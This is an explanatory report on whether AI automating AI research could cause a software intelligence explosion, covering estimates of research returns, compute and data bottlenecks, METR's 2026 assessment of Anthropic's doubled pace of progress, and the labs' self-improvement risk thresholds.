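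The arithmetic is right, but a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones expected λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately with confidence, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

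If *r* is still 1.39 but λ is lower, the acceleration takes longer. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 23 months with λ at 1, and after about 32 months with λ at 0.7. A slower starting pace also delays it. If software efficiency is improving threefold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, and the original 17 months becomes 29. With that slower start and a λ of 1, the tenfold increase takes a little over three years.

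These changes delay the tenfold pace but don't prevent it, so the prediction of a large acceleration is more robust than its date. A change in *r* itself matters much more. Two of the three ranges behind the average extend below 1, and if *r* is below 1, the pace never increases tenfold.

The calculation may also understate the acceleration, because it starts from today's pace, as if handing research over to AI gave no immediate boost. Elsewhere in the paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the around 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the about 500,000 that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one set of research tasks. The frontier companies now employ thousands. Even if most of those AI researchers got in each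 other's way, the first doubling might take much less than four and a half months.

### Does the model still hold under full automation?

The proportional link between software and workforce is exact only when AI does all the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI can't speed up that tenth, the lab can never go more than ten times as fast as it did without AI, however good the AI becomes. The lab can get past that limit only by automating the remaining work, so the speed of automation matters as much as the returns to research. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. That shows it is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow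 down the rest.

The link is also exact only when better software lets a lab run more copies of an AI on the same computing. The estimates of *r* mostly measure how much less computing it takes to *train* a model of a given ability. A lab that can train more efficiently gets a more capable researcher instead of a larger number of them. The modellers assume that the two are worth the same, which Chan and colleagues concede is questionable. The modellers may have underestimated the loop, because many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. But *r* could also be too high, if intelligence has grown much more slowly than training efficiency.

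The assumption that *r* stays constant is also open to doubt. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever. Their result depends on *r* staying constant until software is about 360 times as efficient as at the start. That is not outlandish, given that the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. But if *r* held at 1.39 for only five doublings and then dropped below 1, the pace would peak at just under four times today's after about 14 months, then decline.

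Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the September paper, had already tried to allow for such limits in a paper with Tom Houlden. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) takes a broad range of values for *r*, for the initial boost from automation, and for how far software can improve. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on the judgement used to choose the ranges. They also don't independently support the September calculation, because Davidson worked on both papers and both rely on Epoch's estimates of *r*. He and Daniel Eth, who also co-wrote the September paper, had already made the case for taking a software intelligence explosion seriously in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence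 Explosion?* (2025).

Even with the right *r*, the model may fail when the workforce grows very quickly. Economists have tested it on economies where research grows by a few per cent a year, but an AI workforce could grow a hundredfold in months. The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so an infinite number would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even unlimited copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can add. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to the data.

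The most serious problem is that the data come from a period when computing clusters were growing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that AI improved through larger clusters and better software at the same time. The estimates separate out software's share of the gains, but some software improvements work only because the clusters grew. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so a researcher who invented it on a fixed stock of older chips might have seen little benefit. An *r* measured while the number of chips was growing is therefore likely to be too high for a loop limited to a fixed number. Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three to adjust for scarce compute, which put every one below 1.

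Other omissions make the feedback look weaker. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning and the tools that turn a model into an agent, where labs have recently made much of their progress. AI systems doing research might also learn to get more from small experiments than people do.

More statistical analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Chan and colleagues want labs to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. The labs already have those figures, and outsiders could use them to estimate *r* from the research that AI is actually doing.

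## What could hold the loop back?

The model behind *r* assumes a lab where AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. In a real lab, people still do part of the work, and testing a good idea has to wait for chips. Some of these limits could stop the loop, while others would slow each pass through it or only delay its start.

### Work that AI can't do yet

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instant. The other 20 days remain, so the project can go at most five times as fast. If AI makes 95 days' worth instant, the limit is 20 times. The gain is smaller if the automated work still takes time. If AI does the 80 days' work in eight days, the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast.

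In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated how much an eightfold gain in coding would raise a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, the gain would multiply total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

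Even that exceeds the limit in the 100-day calculation. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding would only double the research and code a researcher produces. People who write eight times as much code must be using it in place of other work, or writing a lot of code that isn't very useful.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become more than 20 times faster, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, coding need be only about five times faster, because researchers would then spend most of their day on it. The estimated uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

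The estimated uplift depends much more on how useful the new code is. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, useful output has risen only 4.4-fold. A version of the calculation that assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift of about 2. Staff may also write code because it has become fun, or build things they would never have bothered to build by hand. Kwa still puts the uplift at around 2.5, though others at METR disagree with him.

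The usual reply to the cap is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. With unlimited AI labour, research could go at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as with people alone. Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is 0, it can't do so at all, and the formula gives the same caps as the 100-day project, 5 at 80 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the caps are about 60 and 2,200. A modest ability to shift effort towards what AI does well therefore raises the limit enormously, although no lab has the unlimited AI labour needed to reach it.

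In this model, research can accelerate without end even though people are always needed. For that to happen, both the cap and the supply of AI labour must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that for each doubling of effort, the cap doubles about 3.5 times (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 8.2), but the supply of AI labour doubles only 1.07 times (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. The supply of AI labour was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them.

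He bases the first figure on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. The figure could be wrong if AI fails some tasks for reasons other than their length. Still, unautomated work looks more likely to delay the loop than to stop it. It would limit the loop permanently only if some necessary part of research were never automated and nothing else could take its place.

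### Computing power for experiments

By design, Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that labs need for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would happen if research labour became abundant, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously.

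A production function describes how inputs combine to make an output. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed this one for software progress:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and ten times the compute, a lab would progress ten times as fast. With ten times the labour on the same chips, it would progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and it would need about 66 times the labour to reach a tenfold speedup.

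"Labour" here means the speed at which everyone works. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts AI help as a fourfold increase in labour if a company would be equally happy with no AI and staff who worked four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because some of their work would overlap.

When Kwa puts his own result into this formula, an uplift of 2.8 for each researcher makes the lab about 1.8 times as fast, despite the eightfold gain in code. Doubling the lab's pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

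The exponents are informed guesses. Greenblatt used 0.6 and 0.4 in an earlier post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*. The 0.4 came from his estimate, based on guesses and poll answers, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly (2.5 is roughly 10^0.4). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the newer exponents to argue that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

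Greenblatt's formula puts no limit on the speed of progress, because enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. At σ = 0, the lab needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. In Greenblatt's formula, σ is 1. If σ is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed, however much labour the lab adds.

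Tom Davidson calculated this maximum in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, giving labour and compute equal weight. He used a different measure of substitution, which converts to these values of σ:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Maximum speed on today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | 102× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1.00 | no maximum |

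The economic estimates he had heard of imply a maximum speed of anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's. Such ceilings also depend on the starting point. If the 4× row applied to a lab with today's chips and a single employee, no amount of extra staff could make that lab more than four times as fast, yet real labs with thousands of staff surely are. The ceiling is low only if labs already have so many researchers for their chips that adding another helps little, and the formula can't be used to work out whether they do.

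Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute, so they looked at how far the labs shifted from people to chips. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute easily. When they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

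An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and a lab triples its compute per researcher. It now spends 50 per cent more on compute for each researcher. The lab has shifted its budget towards the input that became cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers, and the elasticity of substitution is about 1.6.

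Now suppose that the lab's largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train as before. An experiment at that size costs five times as much, and the lab can run only 0.3 times as many per researcher. This time the lab has moved its budget towards experiments even though they became more expensive, presumably because it couldn't do without them. The elasticity is about 0.75.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much confidence. They had only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first rests on better data but fails a basic check. If raw compute were the right thing to count, accounting for the size of training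 runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

If σ is above 1, the threshold for an explosion is still an *r* of 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's part of the research effort grows as the software improves, so with Greenblatt's exponents *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The average of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues used is below that. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set one off. They consider this fairly implausible.

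More efficient software may not help, even though each experiment then needs less compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that it improves the largest training runs by the same proportion, so the lab can still run only as many experiments at that scale as before. Researchers can get round this by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. If their skill at prediction stays fixed, the conditions for an explosion don't change, but an AI that kept getting better at it would in effect keep adding experiments.

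Scarce compute therefore at least slows the loop, and could stop it until the lab gets more chips. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, Anthropic had strong reasons to be adding research compute at the time.

### The length of a training run

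Even with plenty of chips, labs would have to wait for models to train. If a lab spends three months designing a model and three months training it, making the design step instant would only double its pace.

Researchers can shorten a training run. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its software can train a model of the same ability in half the time, instead of using the gain to train a more capable one. It can also improve an existing model between big runs, by doing more reinforcement learning or building a better program around the model.

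The Indian Express reports that three successive unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. New models can arrive within a month or two of each other, although their training runs may have overlapped. Overlapping runs give a lab more models but don't shorten the loop much, because a model has to be usable before it can help design its successor.

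The time it takes to train a model slows the loop but does not stop it. At least for improvements that need a newly trained model, it also rules out the later stages of the simple formula, in which software efficiency doubles every few seconds.

### Data and checkable tasks

A training algorithm can only work with what the data contain, and Epoch AI reports that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, an AI that is good at inventing algorithms would speed up the smaller part of that progress.

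Cunningham and colleagues distinguish data that a lab can improve once from data that it can keep making. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a single boost. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to add to, and AI systems could help design them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found most algorithmic progress lets labs get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

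Practice tasks are easiest to supply in fields like coding, where a program can check the answers. AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms, which is all the loop needs, while advancing slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still broaden, because an AI that is good only at optimising algorithms might find one that learns well from very few examples. A shortage of data or of programs to check answers would slow the loop and make its results uneven, but would stop it only if research depended on skills that AI couldn't practise.

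### Research judgement

Choosing which experiment to run is the most obvious of those skills. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

How much a shortage of compute slows research depends on the lab's judgement about which experiments to run. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 20 large experiments a year and one in ten succeeds. A thousand more ideas of the same quality won't help, because the lab can't test them. An AI that chose experiments well enough to raise the success rate to one in five would double the number of advances, from two a year to four, with the same compute.

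AI shows signs of catching up. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. In another study they cite, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But a study of AI attempts at complete research projects found weaknesses in judgement and execution.

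AI's weak judgement mainly delays the point at which it can run research by itself. Until then, people have to keep choosing the research direction, and their available time is one limit on the speed-up.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Each discovery can be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both brought large gains fairly easily.

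The estimates of *r* already include this effect, so subtracting it again would count it twice. But *r* averages over many kinds of research, and AI won't help equally with all of them. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose total compute is the sum of what its two parts use. If each part uses half the compute and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, the whole process becomes almost twice as efficient and then stops improving until AI can help with the other part.

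Some gains also have a low natural limit. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible rewrite can only double its speed. AI is likely to make the fastest gains on problems like this, where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress feeds on itself for a while and then stalls.

A spurt could still be large. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands, and AI could switch to a new kind when gains from the last one run out. But this is the only limit that automation cannot remove. It ends the acceleration once *r* falls permanently below 1, if the stock of chips is fixed.

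### Chips and power

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, though the discussion so far has mostly treated it as fixed. Kwa estimates that when a lab's compute triples, its research input rises about 1.6-fold even with the same labour. A lab whose compute stopped growing would miss that gain every year, and its AI researchers would have to make up for it before progress could accelerate.

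Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study a harsher case in which experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Slower growth in chips then slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer algorithmic discoveries. The paper's assumption about algorithms rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so its results aren't evidence against one.

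Some algorithms, like the Transformer, also give most of their benefit on bigger clusters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they made full use of the existing chips. But labs may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected their clusters to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that didn't need bigger clusters.

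Speeding up the supply of chips would be hard. Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, and says that much faster growth in compute would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

A single lab has more room to add compute than the world as a whole, because most AI compute probably doesn't belong to the frontier developers. If its models were valuable enough, the lab could rent or buy more of the existing chips before anyone built a new factory. Limits on chips and power would therefore slow the loop, and would halt it only if research labour were a poor substitute for compute. Even then, progress could resume whenever the lab got more chips, at a pace set by construction and electricity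 supply.

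## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks AI probably caused most of this acceleration, though other researchers explain it differently. Anthropic had given METR unusually deep access to its internal data, but METR could publish only part of what it saw.

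### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the assessment on his blog, thezvi.

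*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster, though he accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

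METR takes no payment from the labs, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the labs give it access to models and free use of them. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important points, which METR itself considers less than ideal.

The main published figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is that five extra points roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task, which can only apply to tasks the model fails at least half the time.

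METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated its trend at about 13.6 points a year, so the new pace would be roughly 26 points a year. METR also found that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, a finding Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

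METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than the statistical result. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

### How firm is the doubling?

The result depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that if only released models count, one could argue that Anthropic jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

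Model size would explain a single jump, because Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, which rose 13.6 points a year. One jump of that size would make a year's growth look 1.4 times as fast even if nothing else had changed.

Later models make this explanation less likely. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 162.1 in July. This was slightly above the 161 of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Opus 5 was the first Opus model on the new, higher trend. By November, Anthropic had concluded that a change of slope fits its scores better than a one-time jump, according to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

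The acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR adds models from other labs, so part of it may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The technology writer Ramez Naam made this case about Mythos Preview in April, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*. In his analysis, the model exceeded Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all labs, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. But if Claude was already ahead in April, catching up can't easily explain Anthropic's progress since then.

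| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5× |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7× |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88× (1.62–2.28) |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9× (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other labs' models added | 1.4× |
| METR, range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |

METR's alternative analyses include estimates well below 1.5, the lower bound of its 95 per cent interval. That interval covers the uncertainty within one method of fitting the trend, and the choice of method adds more. Anthropic's estimates don't provide independent confirmation either, because they use the same index and many of the same models.

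The index could mislead in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

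Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models. Labs began releasing those models in late 2024, so METR's reference period already includes much of the gain from them. Another new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in late 2025.

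### What caused it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's merged code supports the same conclusion. He found that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, a doubling would make the lab's software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is only weak evidence, because others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

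AI's share must have risen quickly. When Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people who made the advances, and they had worked with older, weaker models that gave them little help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. A model reflects the tools researchers had while developing it, so Mythos's own contribution could appear only in later models.

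Karthik Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and gives more of the credit to research compute. Anthropic could have had many more chips for experiments even if training compute didn't grow unusually fast.

By Greenblatt's formula, if Anthropic had twice as much research compute as its earlier growth would have given it, the extra chips alone would make progress about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). AI and all other causes would have to contribute a further factor of 1.39 to reach 1.9, so compute would account for almost half of the speedup. With three times the expected compute, the chips would contribute a factor of 1.64 and everything else only 1.16.

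METR saw figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and still arrived at 80 per cent. That deserves some weight, but the redactions prevent readers from seeing how METR accounted for experiment compute. Tadepalli's estimate is easier to follow, but its exponents are informed guesses.

Dean Ball, the AI policy writer who coined "weak recursion", points to inference compute, the computing a lab uses to run its models. With more of it, a lab can run more agents at once or let each agent work longer on a problem. A model can also score higher on some benchmarks with more computing per attempt, which would raise the index without any improvement in training.

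Part of this disagreement is about how to divide the credit between better models and more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab doubles its pace by running better models on many more chips. With the extra chips but the old models, it would have reached only 1.2 times its earlier pace. With the better models but the old number of chips, it would have reached 1.4 times. Taking away the better models therefore removes 80 per cent of the gain, and taking away the extra chips removes 60 per cent. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to more than 100 because each input makes the other more useful.

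What happens if one input stops growing matters more for forecasting. Yearly figures for experiment compute, inference compute and research staff would narrow the dispute considerably. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how much compute they devote to AI research, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Even better, a lab could run an experiment in which some teams keep using last year's model for several months, with the same number of chips as the others, and compare what each group achieved.

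### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the benchmark figures suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Under Greenblatt's formula, a real twelvefold uplift would make the whole lab almost four times as fast (12^0.55 is about 3.9), which is above the top of METR's range. The earlier answer of roughly sixfold would give about 2.7. Some of the difference could be due to a delay, since the work people did with October's model had not yet led to a finished successor.

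METR nevertheless treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Programmers can also badly misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, when it had increased it by 19 per cent. AI tools were much weaker then, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now.

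Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed if many of the extra tasks people finish were not worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

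### How much of the work does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

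The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once Claude passes a threshold. Suppose Claude does 45 per cent of the work on each of 100 tasks of equal size. Six months later it does 55 per cent on 26 of them and still 45 per cent on the rest. The share of tasks it leads has risen from 0 to 26 per cent, but its share of all the work has risen only from 45 to 47.6 per cent.

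The index also doesn't measure speed. A task that Claude leads counts in full even if it takes as long as it did when a person led it. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A year of data from an index with these problems can't support such precise dates.

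Other figures measure how much AI the labs use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.

OpenAI announced in early September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the company's supporting data. Agents now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June their total effort was less than the human staff's. By mid-August, the median researcher with coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth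 used more than $7,000 each.

These numbers measure inputs, so an agent that spends three days on a dead end still adds three workdays to the total. The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to an output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of its coding agent and more available compute, so the cause is uncertain, as it is at Anthropic.

People also remain heavily involved. Agents still rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. OpenAI wrote in September that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

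### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of a set of internal research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research.

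Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But experts judged the work as research, whereas people who build a benchmark from past projects have to define success in advance.

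AI assistants can double the pace of research by making human researchers much faster, even if they can't do research autonomously. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for that. METR's later finding doesn't contradict them, because Anthropic was adding plenty of computing power in 2026, and its results can't show what would have happened without the added computing power.

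METR did find reason to expect further acceleration. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months, although its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment. It had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and had depended on growing compute. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasts that underestimated the first doubling should carry less weight when they predict that a second is far off. However, the first doubling has several possible causes and doesn't make a second inevitable.

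### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for what it would treat as a dangerous acceleration from automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet this threshold, one of which is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

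The other is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Anthropic must compare its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with its fastest sustained progress without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would speed up the lab by less.

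An earlier version of the policy defined the test by effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth. The newer wording matches how Anthropic now measures progress, but it makes the result depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks and reference period.

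OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, was much harder to reach than Anthropic's. It required either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

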